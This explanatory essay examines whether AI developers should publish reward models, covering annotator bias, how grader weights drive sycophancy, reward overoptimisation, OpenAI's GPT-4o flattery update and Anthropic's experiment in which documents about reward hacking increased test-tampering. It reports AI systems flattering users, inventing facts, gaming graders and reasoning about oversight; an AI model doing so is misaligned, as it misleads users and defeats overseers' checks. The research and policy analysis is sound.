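Anthropic's dataset shows how much annotators' choices depend on the task. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the more harmless answer in another. Findeis and colleagues took 100 comparisons from each part and inferred lists of rules from the choices. Every list from the harmless part included a rule against promoting illegal actions, while the lists from the helpful part often concerned a helpful tone and keeping the user engaged. A reader who didn't know about the two tasks might conclude that the judgements came from two groups of people with different morals.

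Anthropic's annotators and Chatbot Arena's visitors reacted differently to refusals, which may reflect the task, the people or both. The annotators had been asked to consider harmlessness, while the visitors were voting on answers to their own requests.

Annotators can also only choose between the answers they are shown. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM used many models, whose answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, so annotators could choose between, for example, practical steps and advice about mindset. If every answer to a question about family life had assumed traditional values, nobody could have recorded a preference for secular ones. To judge whose values a dataset represents, readers therefore need to know how the developer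 produced the answers as well as who chose between them.

### When the annotator is an AI system

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly have language models compare answers, as DeepSeek did for much of DeepSeek-V4's training. For an AI annotator, the equivalent of age or nationality is the model's name and version, the prompt it received, and any written principles it was told to apply.

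Two developers could publish identical principles and end up with quite different preference data, because the result also depends on which model applies them. In the test with reversed AlpacaEval labels, Findeis and colleagues gave the same recovered rules to GPT-4o and to the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4o followed them well enough to do better than chance, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did not, apparently because the rules conflicted with what it had already learned to prefer. Earlier research that Findeis and colleagues cite also suggests that AI annotators reward length even more than people do, at the expense of other qualities.

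Human judgement still enters at an earlier stage, because people wrote the principles and the judging model's leanings come partly from other people's preferences, which its developer may never have released. Readers of a published set of AI-made comparisons can therefore see exactly which answers won, but may be unable to trace whose values determined those choices.

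## How much does a reward model tell us about the finished system?

Knowing whose judgements went into a reward model does not show how closely the finished assistant follows it. The case for publication assumes that a reward model records what the developer trained the assistant to do. In the idealised form of training, an exact formula relates the reward model to the finished assistant, so readers can test part of that assumption with arithmetic.

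### A worked example

Suppose a user shows an assistant a weak business plan. The base model gives a candid answer with probability 0.9 and a flattering one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With β again as the KL penalty, the formula for the ideal policy gives

flattery after training = 0.1 × exp(1/β) / (0.1 × exp(1/β) + 0.9)

With a penalty of 1, the trained assistant flatters 23% of the time. With a penalty of 0.25, it flatters 86% of the time.

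Suppose a second grader scores the candid answer one point higher, and the penalty stays at 1. If both graders have a weight of 1, their scores cancel and flattery stays at 10%. If the first has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, flattery has a net lead of two points and rises to 45%. The ratio of the weights isn't enough to calculate the rate of flattery, because weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are also three to one but give flattery a lead of only half a point and a rate of 15%.

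| Flattery in the base model | Weight of first grader | Weight of second grader | KL penalty | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | none | 1 | 23% |
| 10% | 1 | none | 0.25 | 86% |
| 1% | 1 | none | 0.25 | 36% |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 15% |

A developer that released only the first grader would be releasing the same file for all six assistants.

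Some developers use a reward model in another way, called best-of-N, in which the language model writes N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In the example, the system returns a candid answer only if all N answers are candid. It therefore gives a flattering answer 34% of the time when N is 4 and 81% when N is 16, whether the score gap is one point or a thousandth of a point.

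Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general rule behind the example. Sycophancy is their term for endorsing a user's false belief, but the rule covers any habit that an answer either has or lacks:

change in the habit = p × (1 − p) × (M1 − M0) / Z

p is how often the base model shows the habit. M1 is the average of exp(score / β) over the base model's answers that have the habit, M0 is the same average over those that lack it, and Z is the average over all its answers. In the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.17, or 0.13, so flattery rises from 10% to 23%. If the base model almost never flatters, or almost always does, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes little.

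Comparing average scores can also mislead an inspector, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every candid answer scores 0, while nine in ten flattering answers score −1 and the tenth scores 5. Flattery then has the lower average, −0.4. With a penalty of 10, training reduces flattery from 10% of answers to 9.8%, but with a penalty of 1, it raises flattery to 63%.

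Even so, there is good evidence that an inspector who has the right reward model can use its scores to predict the direction in which it will change a system's behavior. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N to a separate language model's answers. As N grew, the system agreed with users' mistakes more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

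The same paper derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the penalty would be one point and have the same effect as giving the second grader equal weight. The team didn't train a model with this correction. A developer that used such a correction could publish a reward model that favours flattery and still have an assistant that flatters no more than its base model.

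### Three graders at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta in which researchers changed one grader's weight and kept the other two weights fixed. They trained that grader, a reward model, on a million examples to predict which answers users of Meta's chatbot would react to with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The other two graders were a helpfulness reward model, weighted at 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted at 0.3. Each grader had its own set of prompts, unlike in the worked example, where the weights combine three scores for each answer.

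Meta then tested three versions on users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight of the Love grader | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took Love Reactions from about 0.10% of answers to about 0.13%. The answers became more cheerful, and those from both versions trained with the Love grader contained roughly half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

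Someone could have predicted the goodbyes from the training data. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. But without the weights, they couldn't have known whether the assistant would say goodbye only slightly more often or would start saying it to people who weren't leaving.

The Love reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom give them a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta left the fault in place and relied on the safety grader to offset it. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions. Someone who saw only the Love reward model would have expected a much more compliant assistant than the one Meta tested.

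Han and colleagues also used the reward model to measure existing assistants. They scored answers from ten versions that they had not trained directly on Love Reactions, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with live results. Outsiders could do something similar with a published reward model by scoring a finished assistant's answers instead of trying to infer them from its training. The scores would describe only what that reward model measures, and Meta's was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

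### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so training can raise the score by exploiting its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored the results with InstructGPT's.

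The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-N, the true gain followed the formula

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d reaches a / (2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to results for N of up to 1,000 and correctly predicted what would happen at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and needed more divergence both to improve the answers and to spoil them. In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

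More recent work has studied how far it is worth training for a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, further divergence brings no improvement and risks exploiting errors. The team tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of up to 4 billion weights, again with a larger reward model in place of people, and it fitted the results closely. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 12%. Two numbers that a developer could easily publish, M and K, would therefore help outsiders judge whether it had trained too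 hard.

Assistants trained without a separate reward model have the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation appears with direct preference optimisation, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

A 2026 experiment shows which habits fill the gap between score and quality. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained reward models on the same preference data from two base models, Qwen and Llama, and chose a pair with equal accuracy. They then used each to train a Qwen assistant and a Llama assistant. To measure true quality they averaged the scores of two larger reward models. They calculated the share of the improvement that was not real:

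unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in reward model score)

It came to between 41% and 66%. True quality levelled off instead of falling, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

The assistants learned opposite habits from the two reward models. The researchers asked the assistants factual questions, as well as questions on 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

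| Starting model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | before training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen-based one gave higher scores to confident detail, so its assistants made things up. The Llama-based one rewarded signs of diligence, so its assistants explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Each habit appeared in both assistants trained with that reward model, so here the reward model was a better guide to the new habit than the starting model was.

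An inspector could still have missed one of these habits before training. The Llama-based reward model scored invented details and honest uncertainty about equally in the untrained Qwen assistant's answers. Its preference for deflection became visible in the answers the assistant wrote after training. Inspectors should therefore test a reward model on the finished assistant's answers as well as on ordinary text.

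All three experiments treated a larger reward model's scores as correct, but that model may share errors with the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues checked theirs against language models from another family, which agreed with it on about 85% of comparisons. Their assistants had only 1 to 2 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to commercial systems.

### What the starting model contributes

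Some of an assistant's habits predate its training with the reward model. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their assistants would adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested. The two starting models often did, and training barely changed this because the reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as others. Inspectors would have found no preference for sycophancy in either reward model, even though the finished assistants were sycophantic.

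The starting model also affected how much of the improvement was real. The unbacked share was 41% and 43% for the two assistants that started from Qwen, and 61% and 66% for the two that started from Llama. The researchers think training could produce less real improvement in the weaker Llama model.

Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied a subtler kind of value. When people are asked about a friend's awful cake, they weigh being informative against being kind, and also care about appearing to be both. Psychologists use a mathematical model to infer these weights from what someone chooses to say. The researchers applied it to assistants they had trained in eight ways, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods.

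The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. After that, the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the dataset or method. Still, assistants trained on UltraFeedback put more weight on being informative than those trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The two starting models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, had already learned to follow instructions, so their influence includes some earlier tuning as well as pretraining. The test covers only one kind of social situation.

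Reward models keep some of the values of their base models, so a developer that builds its reward model and its assistant on different base models brings in two sets of inherited values.

These results bear on a claim Lambert made in his 2023 Interconnects post, when he first asked for access. He wrote that the reinforcement learning stage is "known to extract all information from the reward model" while it reshapes the base model. He presented this as the general technical consensus and added that the base model brings substantial knowledge of its own.

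He is nearly right under the ideal formula. Anyone who had the language model from both before and after training, and knew the penalty, could calculate the implicit reward and recover the one-point gap in the worked example. But they couldn't recover it from the finished assistant alone, because an assistant that flatters 23% of the time may have flattered that often before training and never received a reward for it.

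With several graders, the change shows only their combined effect, so if two graders cancel out, neither can be detected. Actual training also falls short of the ideal, because the policy learns only from the answers it happens to write, and developers deliberately limit training to avoid overoptimisation. If a developer did extract everything from the reward model, that would include its errors. Lambert's claim is therefore too strong as a description of practice, and it gives no reason to assume that everything in the finished assistant came from the reward model.

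### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a commercial assistant that went wrong in this way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI reacted within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. This eased much of the problem without changing any grader. The next day, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model.

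In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also mentioned that it used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to teach its models to apply the Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. It says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

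OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal used user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made sycophancy worse. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI gave more weight to a grader that sometimes rewards flattery, which reduced the influence of one that discouraged it. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also increased the effect in some cases.

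OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights, or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed. The explanation is more plausible because of Meta's experiment, in which giving more weight to users' reactions produced a more ingratiating assistant.

Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, its evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not test for it when deciding whether to release a model. It weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results from users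 and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

### What would have warned outsiders?

OpenAI had already published the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reader who relied on it would have expected the model to avoid flattering users, but the model became sycophantic.

The primary reward model could have been just as misleading. If it was holding sycophancy in check, as OpenAI believed, outsiders who tested it would have found that it scored candour above flattery. That result would have been accurate, but it would have misled them about the assistant. This is the clearest objection to treating a single released network as a guide to how a system will behave.

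The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would have been more useful. Outsiders could have compared the answers that users liked and disliked, and checked whether users favored agreeable ones too often. They would also have had reason to suspect this in advance. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who asks a question also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it. ChatGPT's users rate the answers to their own questions. The conjecture is untested, and the data alone would not have shown how much weight the new signal had.

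Of the items OpenAI could have published, a list of the graders and their weights before and after the update would have given the best warning. It would have shown that OpenAI had added a signal from users and that the primary signal now counted for less. With access to the graders as well, outsiders could have trained one small open model on the old mixture and another on the new one, then compared how often each flattered users. This might have shown whether the new mixture made flattery more or less common, but it would not have given a reliable estimate of how often GPT-4o flattered users, because GPT-4o had a different starting model.

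A list of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases would have been easier to publish and read. Anyone who knew about sycophancy could have noticed that no test covered it. Researchers had already published questions suitable for such a test, including those Shapira and colleagues later used.

Outsiders with early access to the updated assistant could have asked it those questions directly, without access to any of the graders. That would have been the most reliable way to detect the flattery, though not to explain it. After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for users to give feedback before some launches.

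OpenAI's staff had access to all of these items and still released the update. Publishing them would have helped only if outsiders had asked a question that OpenAI's release tests left out, and had asked it in time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so information published months later would often have described a version no longer in use.

### Habits that spread beyond the reward

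A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a single grader. ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in its metaphors, and its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

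OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit transferred from one condition to the other, and reusing the model's answers as training material probably reinforced it. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

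GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward signal, filtered creature words out of its training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding product, to avoid mentioning the creatures.

Outsiders with query access to the Nerdy grader could have found the preference by scoring matched answers, if they had thought to try goblins. A search through a whole vocabulary, like the one Christian's team ran on open reward models, might have found it without anyone having to guess the word first. Neither method would have let outsiders predict that the habit would spread to ordinary conversations. For that, they would have needed records of which models' answers OpenAI reused, and tests of the assistant without the Nerdy instructions.

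A model could also learn a more general strategy than any particular habit: working out what the grader rewards and producing it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen over the course of some of their capabilities training. A model may think about the grader without trying to please it, and its behaviour alone may not show whether it is trying to.

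Suppose researchers train a model to believe that the grader prefers one style of code, and it switches to that style. OpenAI points out in another post that the model may be trying to satisfy the grader, or may have inferred that the user wants the same style. The training may also just have made the model more likely to think of that style. OpenAI proposes a test in which the model believes that the grader wants one thing and the user or the company's leadership wants another.

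If an assistant did try to give whatever answers the grader would score highly, its behaviour would depend on what it believed about the grading. A published reward model would then be a poor guide to what the assistant does when it believes nobody is scoring its answers. Researchers approach this problem by auditing assistants for hidden objectives.

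## What are the reasons against publishing reward models?

A list of OpenAI's graders might have warned outsiders about the GPT-4o update, but leading developers keep such details private. None of them seems to have explained publicly why it withholds its reward models. When Lambert asked for access to reward models in 2023, he guessed in Interconnects that companies expected nobody to use that access, or feared that competitors would copy their systems.

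Anthropic has come closest to stating a developer's reasons, though it was discussing the release of data rather than a reward model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives Anthropic's arguments for and against releasing conversations in which paid workers had tried to make its assistants misbehave. The arguments against it were that someone could use the conversations to train a harmful system or find weaknesses in Anthropic's products, and that critics could quote the worst examples and cause bad press. The text could also upset readers, and some personal details might have slipped through the filter. Anthropic released the conversations that year because it wanted to encourage open sharing of such results and few others could afford to collect them. The release includes a harmlessness preference model's score for each conversation, but not the model itself.

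### Helping competitors

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* describes competition, which isn't on Anthropic's list, as the main obstacle in practice. Human judgements are expensive. In *Lecture 8*, part of an online course, Lambert puts a typical contract for several batches of human data at about $500,000, and buyers throw out much of the first batches. Suppliers have limited capacity and favour buyers with big budgets and well-known brands, so a small company may struggle to buy good data. A competitor that downloads a finished reward model avoids these costs.

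Publishing a reward model's weights can also reveal most of the private base model it was built on, because a classic reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Lambert's 2023 argument that reward models carried less intellectual property risk than base models is plausible for the query access he was requesting, but not for a release of such weights.

The LessWrong author replied that few companies have the computing power and experience to train a leading assistant, and that companies could still compete through scale, other private data and business partnerships. This is a good answer about small competitors, but a weaker one about a competitor that already has the chips and staff and lacks only the judgements.

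However, a reward model may be worth less to a competitor than it cost to build. Malik and colleagues found that some high-scoring reward models produced poor assistants when the assistant and the reward model came from different model families. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* adds that reward models are often specific to the setting they were built for, and suggests that the best methods may stay private partly for this reason.

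Competitors can also learn from a company's public products. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that one of them, DeepSeek, had asked Claude to grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude "function as a reward model". DeepSeek's campaign involved over 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic didn't say how many were for grading.

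If the accusation is right, competitors want graders, and withholding a reward model doesn't stop a determined competitor from getting a usable grader. Anthropic can ban accounts and look for suspicious patterns, but it could never take back published weights. Claude's verdicts as a judge may also differ from those of the graders that trained it, so whoever used the accounts may not have obtained what Anthropic most wants to protect.

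NVIDIA has released several reward models, but its example doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same without hurting their businesses. NVIDIA said it published one of its models, Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to help others adopt RLHF. It sells chips, so it gains when more companies train models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their assistants.

On present evidence, companies have good commercial reasons to withhold the weights of their latest reward models and the data behind them. These reasons apply much less to annotator instructions, evaluation results or a list of graders. A competitor could learn something about the method from these, but would still have to collect the judgements and train the model.

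### Gaming a known scorer

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different worry, that people who want language models to repeat their ideas could write dishonest text that a reward model scores highly if they know what it favours. The commenter compared this to search engine optimisation, in which website owners write pages to suit a search engine's ranking rules.

The comparison fits some uses of a reward model better than others. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the assistant's own answers, so the author of a misleading web page has no direct way to benefit. The author could gain if a developer used the same reward model to select web text for training or to choose which pages an assistant cites. NVIDIA, for example, used its Nemotron-4 reward model to filter training dialogues, although other models had written most of that text. A developer that publishes a reward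 model could reduce this risk by using a different one to select outside material.

Later models could also read about the scorer during pretraining. Hu, Wright and colleagues report related preliminary experiments at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward while violating the intent of the request. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional world, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. Neither set contains examples of the behaviour. The team continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat.

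| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in a series of internal models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that counted as reward hacking. Another model in the series showed no increase after the "Claude hacks" documents. In the largest model, even the "Claude never hacks" documents raised the share of responses that reasoned about reward, from 0.5% to 2.2%, partly because some of them said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A truthful public description of a reward model might therefore make later models reason more about their scores, even if it doesn't mention cheating.

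*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from these experiments that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make autonomous AI more likely to carry them out. Hu and colleagues tested something very different. Their "Claude hacks" set contained about 150 million tokens, far more than a company would write about one reward model, and none of it described a real scorer. After the models also received more realistic training, the worst effect, tampering with the tests that grade code, disappeared or nearly did, though some smaller effects remained. If the worry is sound, it applies mainly to rubrics and instructions, because a pretrained model learns from readable text and a file of weights isn't readable. Developers could also filter such documents out of their own training data.

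Keeping a reward model secret offers little protection against the most common form of gaming, because a policy finds the model's weaknesses by trial and error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) kept a list of the habits that a policy had exploited during training and retrained the reward model to correct them. The reward model's accuracy stayed about the same, but a policy trained on the corrected version found other weaknesses, most of them new. Fault reports from outsiders therefore can't make a published reward model safe to optimise against.

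Another commenter on LessWrong feared that less careful developers would train too hard against a public reward model, and that the resulting backlash would undo the benefits. The post's author thought this was a fair concern, but saw it as a reason to publish the finished assistant as well. They also expected models with no such training to provoke a stronger backlash than imperfect ones.

Under a proposal in the thread to limit gaming, a company would publish the reward it uses in training and keep a second one hidden for testing. Text written to exploit the published reward would then gain no advantage in the test, unless both rewards had the same weakness. But the hidden reward could determine which assistants the company releases, and the public couldn't inspect it.

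Some evidence suggests that hidden tests are needed. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, examined JudgeBench, a public test of how well models judge answers. Its 154 knowledge questions all include an instruction to repeat the letter of the correct answer five times. Removing the instruction and the repeated letters shouldn't change which answer is right, but when Wang did so, the accuracy of a leading Skywork reward model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, or by about 21 questions. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. Wang thinks the leading model may have learned the test's quirks from its training data, but Skywork hasn't released the data that could settle this.

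The gaming objection is therefore a better argument for keeping some test questions secret than for keeping reward models secret. The objection would be stronger if developers started using published reward models to decide which websites their assistants read.

### Using a scorer to seek harm

A reward model that can identify harmful answers can also help someone produce them. Rewarding low harmlessness scores instead of high ones would train an assistant towards harm. Someone with unlimited access to the reward model could also search for harmful text that it mistakenly scores as harmless. If the developer used the same model to screen its product's answers, an attacker could exploit those mistakes to get harmful answers through.

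The LessWrong author thought that reward models were much safer to release than the most capable language models, because most of an assistant's abilities come from pretraining. That is reasonable for a network that only outputs a number, but not for generative reward models, which are themselves language models. Anyone who releases one has to consider what else it can do. In a statement on open-weights models, Anthropic called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and developers could also judge reward models by whether they have such capabilities.

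A reward model that scores helpfulness could be enough to push an assistant towards complying with harmful requests, without a separate model that scores harm. HackerNoon's *Helpful and harmless AI alignment training improves performance*, a reprint of early Anthropic research, reports that preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert warned that releasing an assistant trained only to be helpful would suit bad actors. But one more general-purpose reward model would add little to what bad actors can already use. Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons have been public since 2022, and a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on public Chatbot Arena votes usually scored unsafe answers above safe ones.

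None of these papers cites a case in which someone used a released reward model or preference dataset to cause harm. This is weak reassurance, because their authors weren't looking for such cases, and a harmful assistant trained with a released model or dataset might never be traced back to it.

The danger would be greater with a scorer trained on specialists' judgements about weapons, because it might distinguish correct dangerous answers from wrong ones. Developers have good reason to withhold such a scorer, or one that also screens live answers. Casper and colleagues point out that companies can often describe their safety measures without giving details that others could implement. For ordinary reward models that score tone, helpfulness and refusals, the case for publication is stronger on the present evidence.

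### Contracts with data suppliers

A company may be willing to publish its preference data but have no right to, as happened to Hugging Face with some of the data it bought. The suppliers make their money by selling data, so they had little reason to let a customer give it away. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Hugging Face team lost "many, many hours" to planning and negotiating releases. He also wrote that Meta's Llama 2 team wanted to disclose its training data but that the lawyers refused.

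Some purchased data does become public. In his lecture, Lambert gives the example of No Robots, a dataset that his team at Hugging Face commissioned from a supplier and put online in 2023. Buyers can therefore negotiate the right to publish, but they may have to pay more, and a supplier with many other customers can refuse. Lambert thought that collecting the data in-house would probably avoid the problem, but that Hugging Face was unlikely to have the money and time.

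A restrictive contract is a sound legal reason not to publish data that a company has already bought. It is a poor excuse for future purchases, because a large customer can ask for publication rights before it signs. A restriction on releasing comparisons also may not cover the instructions given to annotators. Lambert says that people outside a lab normally never see these instructions, although the buyer and supplier agree on them in detail. OpenAI once published the full instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them. Lambert recovered a copy and put it online.

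### Users and annotators

Preference datasets contain conversations in which people reveal private things. Anthropic searched its red-team data for patterns that looked like addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, checked a sample by hand and removed every match. The company accepted that the filter would delete some harmless text and miss some private text. The assistant had invented some of the personal details, including an address that didn't exist.

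Anthropic had told these workers to make the assistant behave badly, warned them not to include personal details, and said it might publish their conversations without naming them. People who click a thumbs-up button in a chatbot, by contrast, may be discussing an illness or a divorce and are unlikely to expect strangers to read it. Removing their names may not hide who they are, because the story itself can identify them. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data behind the GPT-4o update would have been useful to outsiders, but it is among the hardest data to publish responsibly.

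Publishing only the weights reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Casper and colleagues note that assistants trained with RLHF have revealed sensitive private information. Someone's words are harder to extract from a reward model that returns only a number than from a generative one, which writes text and might repeat some of its training data.

Publishing data about annotators can compromise their privacy. Datasets such as Community Alignment record annotators' politics, education and country. The more of these details a dataset contains, the easier it is to work out who an annotator is, and their recorded choices may include opinions on religion or politics. Anthropic's red-team data lists each worker's number and recruitment platform but omits age, gender and similar details. This protects the workers but prevents readers from checking whether one group judged differently from another.

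Publication can also help annotators. According to the datasheet for Anthropic's release, workers on MTurk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and those hired through Upwork earned at least $20 an hour. Hugging Face had no such overview of the people who produced its data. In Interconnects, Lambert describes paying extra for annotators in the United States as "damage control", because the team knew it would not fully know or control working conditions and pay.

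Privacy is the strongest of these objections to publishing users' conversations, and a company shouldn't publish them without clear consent. A company can ask paid annotators for consent before they start work and decide which of their personal details it needs to release. It can publish pay, instructions and overall demographic figures without identifying individual annotators.

### Misreading and polishing

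A journalist with access to a reward model could use it to score two politicians and report that the company prefers one. The result might depend on the wording of the question, and the difference in scores might be too small to affect the assistant. The company may not have chosen that preference either, because reward models inherit leanings from their base models. Christian and colleagues warn that removing such leanings across many values at once might take even more data than their experiments suggest.

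Publishing a single grader can be especially misleading. Anthropic's early preference models that judged mainly harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. Someone who saw only one of those models could conclude that Anthropic wanted an assistant that refused to help, when the company was training assistants on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness.

Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by publishing the other graders, their weights and the name of the base model. They can't prevent every unfair headline, but when the reward model is public, other people can repeat the test with different wording and show that a claim was wrong. Inherited leanings also deserve criticism if they matter, because the company still chose to train its assistant on them.

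Bad press could push a company to improve only what outsiders measure, which might make a reward model look better while leaving it exploitable. In the 2026 experiment in which a policy found new weaknesses, the corrected reward model no longer had the listed faults and was about as accurate as before, but the policy could still exploit it.

Outside criticism has led to some progress, though it has been slow. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced preference models' biases towards excessive agreement, padding and vague claims to the training data of widely used reward models. Further training on examples designed to counter these biases reduced average miscalibration, a measure of how far the models' preferences departed from people's, by 6.9%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy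 and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards particular answer positions. A simple correction inside the network reduced some of the biases without making the scores worse overall, but did not reduce others.

Researchers could make these corrections because they had the models, and in the first case the training data too. Partial publication gives them less to work with. Zhilin Wang points out that a developer who releases weights without data can tune a model to public tests with little chance of discovery, while one who releases everything invites scrutiny and may rank lower for being honest. He compares this to a used-car market in which buyers can't recognise the good cars, so honest sellers leave. As an immediate remedy, he proposes that leaderboards label each model as open-source, open-weight or closed,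 so that readers can see which results outsiders can check.

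## What can outsiders learn without full publication?

Most objections to publishing reward models concern the weights and the preference data. A developer can keep both private and still describe its training in writing, let researchers send texts to a reward model for scoring, or let auditors examine the system under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers call it "structured access" when a developer lets chosen outsiders query or inspect a system under conditions, without releasing it. Outsiders can also study language models that are already public to work out part of what their training rewarded.

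### What a written account can establish

The checklist that Casper and colleagues drew up for companies using RLHF gives a reason for each item.

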